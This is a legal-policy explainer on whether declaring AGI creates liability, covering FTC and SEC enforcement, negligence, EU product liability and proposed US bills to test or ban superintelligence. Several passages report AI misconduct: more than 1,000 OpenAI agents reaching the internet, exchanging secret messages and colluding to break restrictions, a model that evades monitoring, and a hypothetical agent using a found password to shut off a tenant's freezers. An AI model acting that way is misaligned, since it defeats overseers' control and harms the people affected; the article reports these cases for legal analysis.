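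The FTC used this rule against Workado, which advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC put the true figure at 53%, according to the law firm Benesch. The FTC also alleged that Workado claimed to have developed the detector using blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the underlying model could classify only academic writing effectively. *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims* (Goodman and Metrey, 2025) reports that the order became final in August 2025. Workado paid no penalty, but it must now have "competent and reliable evidence" for any claim about how well its detectors work, and it had to email eligible customers about the settlement.

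The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each later breach of an order. It sometimes obtains money for customers too. Air AI, a startup that the FTC said had misled small businesses about growth and refunds, agreed to an $18 million settlement, but CFO Dive reports that its operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest.

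DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, points out that several of the FTC's recent AI cases rest on claims that companies could not support, rather than on claims that were plainly false. That would make a case about AGI easier to bring, because the FTC would only have to prove that the company had no good evidence for its claim, not that the model fell short of AGI.

The FTC might not want to bring such a case. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review investigations that could "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Mondaq, a site for legal commentary. But Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, found that enforcement against misleading AI claims had not softened.

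### Is "we have reached AGI" a statement of fact?

The law tolerates vague boasts such as "the best coffee in town", which lawyers call puffery, because reasonable customers don't treat them as facts. A claim such as "98% accurate" is not puffery, because someone can check it. A bare statement that a model is AGI is probably closer to puffery, though the wording makes a large difference. There is no agreed test for AGI, and Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the term's meaning has shifted since it spread beyond technical papers.

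| Statement | How a court would probably treat it | What could make it unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| "Welcome to the AGI era" | Sales talk | Very little |
| "I think our model is AGI" | Opinion | The speaker doesn't believe it, or is hiding test results that contradict it |
| "Our board has found that our model meets our published definition of AGI" | Partly fact | The board made no such finding, or had no serious evidence |
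| "Our model beats trained staff in 60% of occupations" | Fact | The figure is wrong or the company can't support it |

Brockman's remarks fall in the top half of this table. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and left the verdict to others. The developer in Case A, which formally declares its model AGI, is more exposed to liability. If it has published a definition, it can't easily argue that the word means nothing. The FTC also looks at what customers would take a claim to imply. A small-business owner might reasonably think that AGI can do the bookkeeping unsupervised, and pay extra for it.

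Another of Brockman's remarks that day is easier to test. The Next Web reports that the US government looked at Astra before release and that, by Brockman's account, officials did not ask for any changes. If a company presented a statement like that as government approval, it would be making a false factual claim, because the voluntary scheme does not grant approval.

### The FTC's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

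The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, but there is no public sign that it is asking about AGI. On 14 October 2026 it sent each company a document demand more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the request covers marketing materials as well as security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

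These demands gather evidence and are not a finding that either company broke the law. They could still matter for a claim of AGI, because marketing files may show what a company's staff expected customers to understand by the term. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency could use such testimony to find out what an executive meant by a public claim and what evidence supported it.

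State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws. A group of them sued OpenAI on 14 October for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. California's SB 53 has its own rule on misleading statements, but that rule concerns catastrophic risk and probably wouldn't cover a company simply saying it has built AGI.

### Misleading investors

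The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has also punished companies for exaggerating their use of AI. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, neither of which admitted or denied the charges. According to Fortune (2024), Delphia had falsely claimed to use AI to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", and Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". CFO Brew (2024) gives the penalties as $225,000 for Delphia and $175,000 for Global Predictions. Delphia's penalty would equal less than four hours of revenue for the developer in Case A, which takes in more than $500 million a year.

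Lawsuits by investors could cost far more. For ordinary securities fraud, investors have to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something material, that they relied on it when they bought or sold shares, and that it caused their loss. Law360 (2026) counts seven AI-related securities cases in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025.

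Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025) divides these cases into those about overstated abilities and those about understated risks. A company that said it had built AGI could face either kind. If the model disappointed, investors could complain that the company had oversold it. If the model caused a disaster, they could complain that the company had promoted its abilities without explaining the danger.

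### Does a planned stock offering change the answer?

OpenAI was already preparing a public share offering when Brockman spoke. It had filed confidentially in June, though Fortune (2026) quotes it as saying it had "not decided on timing yet". Before a company files publicly, US law restricts publicity that might increase demand for its shares. A short notice is allowed if it contains only permitted details, which is why Anthropic added to its own announcement that it was "not an offer to sell securities".

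A company preparing to sell shares can normally keep publishing product news for customers, and the Astra launch probably qualifies. An executive who told investors that the company had built AGI would be taking a bigger risk. The SEC can delay an offering over statements like that, and people who bought shares may be able to demand their money back. Google faced this problem before its 2004 IPO, when Playboy published an interview with its founders, and it reprinted the interview in its prospectus.

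The rules become stricter for the registration statement, the document that a company files in order to sell shares to the public. People who bought in the offering don't have to prove that the company knew a statement in it was false. Suppose the developer in Case A sold 100 million shares at $50, after claiming in its registration statement that its model was AGI and supporting this with false test results. If the price had fallen to $40 when the buyers sued, and they all still held their shares, they could claim up to

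100 million × ($50 − $40) = $1 billion

minus any part of the fall that the company could show had another cause. Forecasts are riskier too, because the statutory protection for forward-looking statements doesn't cover initial public offerings.

A sincere opinion is still fairly safe. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about a registration statement, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if it omits facts about its basis that investors would need. Omission is the most likely problem for a claim of AGI. If a company tested its model on economically valuable work, got poor results and then told investors it believed it had reached AGI, leaving out those results could be a serious omission. When Anthropic told the SEC that it had met its threshold for automating AI research, it reduced this risk by disclosing that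 the conclusion rested partly on what it expected of future models.

The AGI label matters most in claims of deception. In Case B the developer makes no declaration, so nobody can sue it for making a false one, although it could still be liable for inflating test scores or hiding risks.

### Negligence

To win a negligence case, an injured person generally has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm through that failure. Courts ask whether the company should have foreseen that kind of harm, and a company's statement that it has built AGI may be evidence that it knew how much the system could do.

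Suppose a landlord uses the large model from Cases A and B as an agent to cut a building's energy bill. The agent finds a password in a shared folder, logs in to the controls of a tenant's cold store and switches off the freezers overnight. Food worth $2 million spoils, and the tenant sues the developer. The developer could have made the agent ask a person before using any password nobody had given it, which would have cost $200,000 a year.

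American courts sometimes apply a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A company is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Here, $200,000 is less than P × $2 million only when P is above 10%, so the tenant has to show that the developer should have expected more than a one-in-ten chance of such an accident each year.

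In Case B, the tenant would ask for the developer's test records. If they showed that the agent had often used passwords it found, the tenant would have a strong case without any statement about AGI. If the developer had done little testing, it could argue that nobody expected the agent to behave like this. In Case A, the tenant would have a good reply to that argument: the developer had formally declared that its model could match people at most mental work, and most office workers can use a password they find in a shared folder. But the declaration doesn't show how often the agent exceeds its instructions, so it can't establish P.

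Calling the system AGI might have more effect on how a jury divides the blame. The landlord in Case A could say that it supervised the agent less because the developer had called it AGI. If, to use invented percentages, the jury put 30% of the fault on the landlord in Case B but only 10% in Case A, a developer that had to pay only its own share would owe $1.4 million in Case B and $1.8 million in Case A. A company that encourages customers to trust its product can expect to bear more of the blame when they do.

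The declaration may be used as evidence in court even if the speaker calls it a personal belief, as Brockman did. US courts generally admit statements by a company's officers about matters within their jobs, though a jury might give a loose remark little weight. Since January 2026, California has also barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

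Specific warnings would usually be more useful to lawyers than the word AGI. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious, Fried reports. Anthropic warned in its share filing that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Its chief executive, Amodei, had gone further in September, warning that AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to take over the internet in only six to 12 months. Either company would find it hard to argue later that it could not have foreseen an agent getting into somebody else's computer.

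### The EU's new product liability rules

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person can claim compensation from a manufacturer without showing that it was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

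The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

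The directive would not help the tenant with the cold store, because it compensates only individuals and excludes property used exclusively for work. If the agent had instead turned off the heating in someone's flat and made them ill, that person could claim compensation.

A declaration of AGI could matter slightly, because courts consider how a company presents its product. If the developer in Case A had advertised an AGI that could safely run a home by itself, people would be entitled to expect that. But this expectation would come mostly from the promise of safety, which the developer in Case B could also make without mentioning AGI.

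Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states can restrict this defence. The test is objective, so it doesn't depend on what the company called its model or believed about it.

### Is advanced AI an abnormally dangerous activity?

American courts already impose liability without fault for a few activities, such as blasting with explosives. A company that damages a neighbour's house by blasting has to pay, however careful it was. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, such an activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

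Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI in this way. Nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so a developer could take every reasonable precaution and still leave a serious risk. Negligence law handles this badly because courts examine whether the developer skipped a particular precaution, and they are unlikely to decide that the company should not have built the model at all. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would have a reason to consider whether to build it.

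The main objection is that the danger of AI depends on how people use it. Blasting is always dangerous, but the same AI model might draft a contract or control a chemical plant. Many accidents would also come from missing precautions, as in the cold store, and negligence law already covers those. Millions of people use AI, so it looks like a common activity, but Weil can reply that very few companies train the most advanced models. The objection about risk is harder to answer, because a court would need evidence that a carefully released model still poses a highly significant risk of physical harm. Without legislation, most courts would probably refuse to extend the rule.

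The declaration in Case A would add little to such a claim, because it describes what the model can do, not how dangerous it is. A company's statements about danger are closer to the legal test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This still falls well short of admitting that the risk is highly significant, since companies selling shares list remote dangers as well as likely ones, and Anthropic's list of risks filled 93 of the filing's 335 pages.

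## Which proposed laws would regulate or ban human-level AI itself?

Two bills in the US Congress, neither of which has passed, come closer than any law in force to treating human-level AI as its own legal category. Both call it "artificial superintelligence", a term that usually means AI well beyond human ability. But one bill defines the term broadly enough to include much of what people call AGI, and the first summary of the other bill did too. The 2025 bill would require developers of very large models to take part in government testing. The September 2026 bill would ban superintelligence and send people to prison for building it.

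### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), usually known by its number, S. 2938, is the work of Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. Under its definition, an artificial superintelligence has all three of these characteristics, or is easy to modify so that it has them:

1. It can work well on its own for long periods, pursuing broad goals in settings without fixed limits.
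2. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
3. It could potentially modify or improve its own functions in ways that might plausibly get round human control, which would pose "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The second characteristic is close to the usual definition of AGI, since a system only has to match people. The first resembles the "highly autonomous" part of OpenAI's charter. A chatbot sold only to answer questions would lack the first characteristic. But software that lets a chatbot use tools and keep working is fairly easy to add, so the chatbot might still count as easy to modify.

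The words "potentially" and "plausibly" make the third characteristic narrow the definition less than it seems to. A system that can do most cognitive work can presumably write programs, which engineers use to change AI models. The developer of an AGI would therefore find it hard to show that its system could never change itself in a dangerous way. Most systems that deserved the name AGI would probably meet all three parts of the definition.

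However, meeting the definition doesn't give a developer any duties. Those depend on a separate term, "advanced artificial intelligence system", which means any system that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. On request, they would also have to hand over:

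- the system's code
- its training data
- its weights
- the software that runs it
- detailed information about its design and training.

These duties would begin when the developer took steps to start training. Unlike the state laws, the bill has no revenue threshold, so it would also cover a small company that substantially modified someone else's very large model.

A developer that didn't comply could not release the system and would have to pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill sets no maximum, whereas California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in about $1.37 million a day, so the minimum fine would take 73% of its revenue for as long as the violation lasted. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year would take in $1 million in under 11 minutes, so a court would have to go well above the minimum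 for the fine to have much effect.

The bill gives the department no power to fail a model. The department's testers would use attacks at least as strong as those they expected in the real world, then give the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them. A developer that had cooperated fully could release the model the day after receiving an alarming report without breaking this law. But the report would show that the developer knew about the danger, which would put it at large risk in any later negligence case.

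The release ban also applies only to access "outside the custody of the developer", so a company could use a model internally without triggering the ban. The company would still have to take part in the testing and supply whatever the department asked for.

### Superintelligence as a subject for study

S. 2938 treats superintelligence only as a subject for government study. The Energy Department's programme would help Congress work out whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, officials would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". The bill wouldn't authorise nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership of a company or its assets. That would take another Act of Congress, and the Constitution would normally require the government to pay the owners.

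The department would have 360 days after the bill became law to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, and would update its plan at least once a year. The plan would have to cover licensing and ways to keep the rules relevant as training became more efficient. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

A loose definition is sensible here because officials can study systems that might be superintelligent without deciding which ones are, just as the Pentagon's committee can plan for AGI without a definition. It would be much riskier in a criminal law, where a prison sentence could depend on the meaning of "plausibly".

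The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" is broad for the same reason. It includes a system that deceives its operators or acts beyond the scope they intended, or tries to, even if nobody is killed or injured. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would almost certainly count, although a California official thought it fell outside that state's reporting rule. But S. 2938 wouldn't require companies to report incidents unprompted, so the department would learn about them from its tests and from the information it requested.

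### The Sanders–Casar bill and its two definitions

Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Tex.) announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. They introduced it on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate. Its definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed between those dates.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the first summary by sponsors Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" people's capabilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The ban would have included AGI as most people use the term, because a system only had to equal people. It could also have included some systems that weren't quite AGI, since "a broad range" of tasks may be fewer than most tasks.

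The version they introduced covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press story based on an early copy of the bill, also describes a system that "exceeds" human ability, as does Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Under that wording, a system that did every kind of office work exactly as well as a typical employee would no longer count as superintelligent.

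A system that matched people without exceeding them would be unusual, though. AI models work faster than people and tend to be much better at some tasks and worse at others, so a model that matched people in nearly every field would probably exceed them in many. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform" humans at most economically valuable work. A system that met that definition could therefore be a banned superintelligence under the introduced bill, or very close to one.

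The bill's second definition covers any system that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and then do so, regardless of how the system compares with people. The first summary gave overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example. A system might conceivably meet this definition through hacking and persuasion while being poor at most other work. Testing whether a system meets it would be very difficult, because nobody could safely let the system try.

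### Abilities that would be illegal before superintelligence

The ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" could affect companies much sooner than the ban on superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill as covering any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. Five of them appear in the accounts by Reason and Roll Call:

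- the capacity to automate AI research and development or greatly accelerate it
- getting round restrictions to hack into computers
- helping someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions.

As Reason describes the text, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that had even one of these, and deployment would include use inside a company. That is considerably wider than S. 2938, which restricts only release. An investor could break the law by funding a banned system, and a university by keeping a copy.

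Anthropic's November filing about its own threshold for automating AI research rested partly on expected future models, so it doesn't prove that any existing model has the banned ability. A prosecutor would certainly still be interested in it, and equally in OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra in cybersecurity, given the item on hacking.

"Deceiving humans" could be the broadest item on the list. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie when a user asks for one for a novel or for fraud-detection training. If the bill covered that, it would ban most chatbots. A court might read the words as covering only deception that the system starts itself, but developers would want that limit written into the bill before they risked a prison sentence.

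### The pause, the new department and the penalties

Stan reports that the bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI systems, which its summary defines as those trained with 10^25 operations or more. The EU's AI Act instead requires testing and reporting for systems above that amount.

The threshold is not especially high by current standards. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens, like the one in Case C, would reach it with

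10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^11

active parameters. That is 110 billion, a little over twice as many as the Case C model has. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs. Smaller and more specialised models would indeed avoid the pause, but it would still stop work on the main products of the largest AI companies.

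The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Government departments are rarely fully staffed, so whoever runs the department would have a lot of control over the date. A president could shorten the pause by declaring the department ready with a few hundred people, or prolong it by leaving senior posts empty.

After the pause, any company wanting to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Under this licensing system, a government body could refuse permission. The June 2026 executive order disclaims any such power, and S. 2938 leaves it for the Energy Department to consider.

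People who broke the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors' first summary called "the corporate death penalty", an informal term for forcing a company to close. Sanders and Casar compared the prison terms to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. According to Reason, the criminal penalties would also apply to reckless violations, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to build a banned system. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious risk without a good reason.

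### The case for the ban

Sen. Bernie Sanders mainly argues that AI companies are losing control of their systems and have admitted it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from his office, cites the Hugging Face attack, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the attack. Sanders also cites similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta.

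According to the press release, OpenAI and Meta had committed to stopping development if their models became too dangerous to operate safely, and Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. None of them, according to the release, had "taken meaningful steps to back up these words".

That was too harsh on OpenAI, which had already paused some training and delayed parts of Astra's release. It was fairer to Anthropic, which had dropped its commitment to pause on its own. The argument for a law doesn't depend on every company having broken its word, because a company that keeps a promise this year can rewrite it next year. Casar also makes a good point that no other industry sets safety rules by its own tolerance for risk.

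Some people who build these systems support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, backed it because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". A handful of signatures isn't enough to tell how common this fear is inside either company.

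### The case against it

Reason mainly objects that the bill would outlaw AI for what it might do later, and that its wording already covers models in use. The sponsors' September press release claimed that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If so, they have the first precursor characteristic, and using them would be a crime under the bill.

The objection is strong, but judges start from the words of a law, not a press release, and a defendant could argue that "automate" means doing the whole job without people. Then a model that only helps researchers would be legal unless it "greatly" accelerated their work, and the company would have to guess how much acceleration that means. That is a serious problem in a criminal law, because American courts can refuse to enforce one that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids.

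Supporters could reply that a ban on precursors has to cover current models to be useful. If the ban applied only once a system exceeded people in most domains, the system might already be able to escape or copy itself. Reason's objection doesn't really address this. The sponsors could meet both concerns by keeping the ban and adding measurable tests for each ability, with a civil penalty for borderline cases.

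The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that worries about the same risks, also declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Earlier that month, he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi.

The other main objection is competition with China. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry and elsewhere had opposed a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones didn't, the US could lose its lead and still face the danger. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, but the domestic pause would take effect without them. The strength of this objection depends on how far behind the Chinese companies are and how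 long the pause lasts, and the staffing condition makes the pause's length very hard to predict.

### Blackburn's draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, has drafted a much wider bill, known for short as the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her office's December 2025 outline includes an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program at the Department of Energy, as does S. 2938. The program would evaluate advanced systems and collect data on how likely they are to cause incidents such as a loss of control.

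Other parts of the draft would affect companies long before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived. *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from Sen. Blackburn's office, describes a duty of care on AI developers to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users. Certain companies and federal agencies would also have to report AI's effects on jobs, including layoffs, to the Department of Labor every quarter. The duty of care resembles the negligence rules that courts already apply, so it would cover developers of both AGI and simple chatbots. The foreseeable harms would differ, because a more capable system can do more kinds of harm.

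### Three other ways to set a limit

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published *Keep the Future Human* in 2025. He treats AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, which conveniently have the same initials. His tiers depend on how many of the three a system has to a high degree:

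| High in | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Depends on the risk and use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A stricter safety case, including proof that people can control the system and shut it down |

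Above these tiers, he would prohibit any model that took more than 10^27 operations to train or that ran at more than 10^20 operations a second, until countries agreed to raise the cap.

This system treats specialised AI better than either bill does. A program that predicts how proteins fold can be highly intelligent without being general or autonomous, and would need little supervision. Aguirre sees the danger in combining intelligence, generality and autonomy. The hard part is deciding when a system is high in each. A regulator might measure autonomy by the length of task a model can finish alone, but that length depends heavily on the success rate required, as it does for GPT-6 Astra.

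OpenAI proposed another measure in November 2026: limits set by perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads part of a text and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is found by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Suppose the model assigned probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the correct tokens in a two-token text. Its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen at random among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

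One clear advantage of perplexity as a legal limit is that it measures part of what training produces, whereas compute measures what a developer puts in. If better methods let a small company train a very capable model with little compute, the compute figure would not reflect the improvement, but the perplexity figure might.

A law setting this limit would need a common unit, such as a score per character, because models that divide text into different tokens can't be compared directly. The test text would have to be secret, because a model can memorise what it has seen. Perplexity is also a poor measure of what later training adds. A developer can use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and could even make those predictions worse on purpose to stay within the limit. Human performance wouldn't work as a cut-off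 either. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that fairly small language models already beat people at predicting the next token, years before anyone seriously called a model AGI.

Microsoft called in December 2026 for mandatory testing and legal limits on AI. The request matters partly because Microsoft sells AI itself and has invested heavily in OpenAI. S. 2938 would already make testing mandatory, and a company could comply with it at moderate cost. Legal limits are a much bigger request, because Congress would have to decide what result stops a release, who can overrule that decision, and whether the limits apply to models that a company keeps for itself. Companies that agree on testing may well disagree on these questions.

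### Cases A, B and C under the two bills

Cases A and B involve the same large model, which is formally declared AGI only in Case A. Case C involves the small model that its developer and outside testers call AGI.

| Rule | Cases A and B | Case C |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938: testing and disclosure | Required from the start of training | Not required |
| S. 2938: release | Banned unless the developer complies | No restriction |
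| S. 2938: superintelligence | Studies and options only | Studies and options only |
| Sanders–Casar: pause | Applies | Does not apply |
| Sanders–Casar: charter and approval | Required after the pause | Not required on size |
| Sanders–Casar: superintelligence ban | Applies if the model exceeds people in most domains or could disempower humanity | Same |
| Sanders–Casar: precursor ban | Applies if the model has any listed ability | Same |

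Under S. 2938, the declaration in Case A would not add a duty. The model is 4.8 times over the threshold, so the developer would have to take part in testing anyway. If it refused to hand over the weights for 30 days, it would owe at least $30 million in both Case A and Case B. The declaration might influence the Energy Department's advice to Congress, since officials judging whether superintelligence was likely would hardly ignore a company's formal announcement of AGI. But they could test the same model in Case B, and the tests would be better evidence than the declaration.

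Under S. 2938, the developer of the small model in Case C would have no duties to the government, even if the model had all three characteristics of superintelligence, including the one about escaping control. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution of Congress approving it became law. Customers might have been using the model for a year by then.

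The Sanders–Casar bill would stop work on the large model in Cases A and B, with or without a declaration, because the model is at 48 times the threshold for the pause. The developer would then need the department's approval to deploy it. If the model exceeded people in most domains or had a precursor ability, approval would not exempt it from the bill's separate ban on such systems.

The declaration could be important evidence in a criminal trial under this bill. A prosecutor would have to prove what the model could do and that the people responsible knew about the risk. In Case A, the board's formal decision would help prove both, especially if it used OpenAI's definition, under which AGI outperforms people. A declaration that the model only matched people would help less. In Case B, the prosecutor would have to rely on test results, internal messages and employees' testimony.

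This would give companies a strong reason never to declare AGI. It could also give them a reason to test less, because a developer that avoided testing its model might argue that it didn't know about a particular risk. A court might reject that argument from a leading AI company, but it would be safer for the law to require the tests and punish people who skipped them.

The legal position would change most in Case C. The small model used 45% of the computing that would bring it under the pause, so its developer could keep working while larger rivals stopped. But the reported bans on superintelligence and its precursors have no minimum size. A model that can do most cognitive work can very likely write and run machine-learning experiments, and the outside tests would be evidence of that. Its developer could go from having no duties under S. 2938 to facing 20 years in prison under the Sanders–Casar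 bill. Its investors, and customers who held copies, could also face legal risk.

The ban would apply even more clearly in Case C if the sponsors had kept the definition in their first summary. A model that outside testers agreed was AGI would match people across a broad range of tasks, so the developer could do little to contest the ban. Under the introduced wording, the developer could at least argue that its model was only as good as people.

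### Prospects in the next Congress

Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless they become law first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, shows that the Senate sent the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to its commerce committee in September 2025, and records no floor debate on it by June 2026.

When the Sanders–Casar bill appeared, Fortune reported that it was unlikely to pass under Republican control. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said its level of support was unclear. Democrats have since won both houses, and progressives were already calling the ban a top priority for Congress and the party's 2028 presidential candidates, according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026). But Democratic control doesn't guarantee enough votes for a ban, and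 many Democrats have shown no sign of wanting a new cabinet department with the power to close AI companies.

Casar seems to have accepted this. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" covering only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might attract some Republicans. That is plausible, since Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, have already united against data centres. A shorter bill would still have to define recursive self-improvement. The longer bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it, according to Reason. AI companies already use AI to speed up their own research, so Congress would have to decide how much of that to forbid.

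Any of these bills would also need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Trump told the UN in September that whoever wins the AI race "wins", and he opposes international control of the technology. A ban or a pause therefore has very little chance of becoming law before his term ends in January 2029. A testing programme like the one in S. 2938 has a better chance, because the bill began with a sponsor from each party, Blackburn's own draft includes a programme with the same name, and six leading AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. If such a programme passes, developers of the largest models would have to open them to government testers, but the developer of a small AGI would not.

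## Is AGI a workable legal trigger?

AGI would make a poor trigger for a ban or for heavy legal duties. It has no agreed measure, a system can be very dangerous without being AGI, and companies often have strong reasons to claim or deny that they have built it. It might still work for a lighter purpose, such as prompting a government to review its laws.

A good trigger has four properties:

- It tracks the danger, so the rule covers the systems that could do serious harm and few others.
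- People outside the company can check it.
- It applies early enough to prevent the harm.
- It is hard to game, so a company can't change its legal position without changing how dangerous its system is.

Whether an AI system is AGI is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) lists several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can create a virus capable of causing a pandemic, AI that can attack power grids, and AI that can do all AI research without people. A rule that took effect only once AGI existed might come too late for any of these.

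Generality still matters. Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI with narrower abilities than people will remain a tool, while AI that can do almost everything a person can might act as an independent agent. Such a system could combine ordinary abilities in ways its developer had not thought to test, so a list of specific dangers might not cover it.

AGI would also trigger duties late. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, but it can test for AGI only once it has a model, which its own staff may already be using. Progress can also be sudden. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported in March that leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a model in an unfamiliar environment without instructions. Just over five months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software. A government that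 had planned to act when models reached 20% would have had very little warning.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Checking whether a system is AGI is difficult, but researchers have made serious attempts. In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. The group rates a system on how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them compared with people skilled at those tasks.

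| Level | Performance across a wide range of mental tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as good as the top 10% |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

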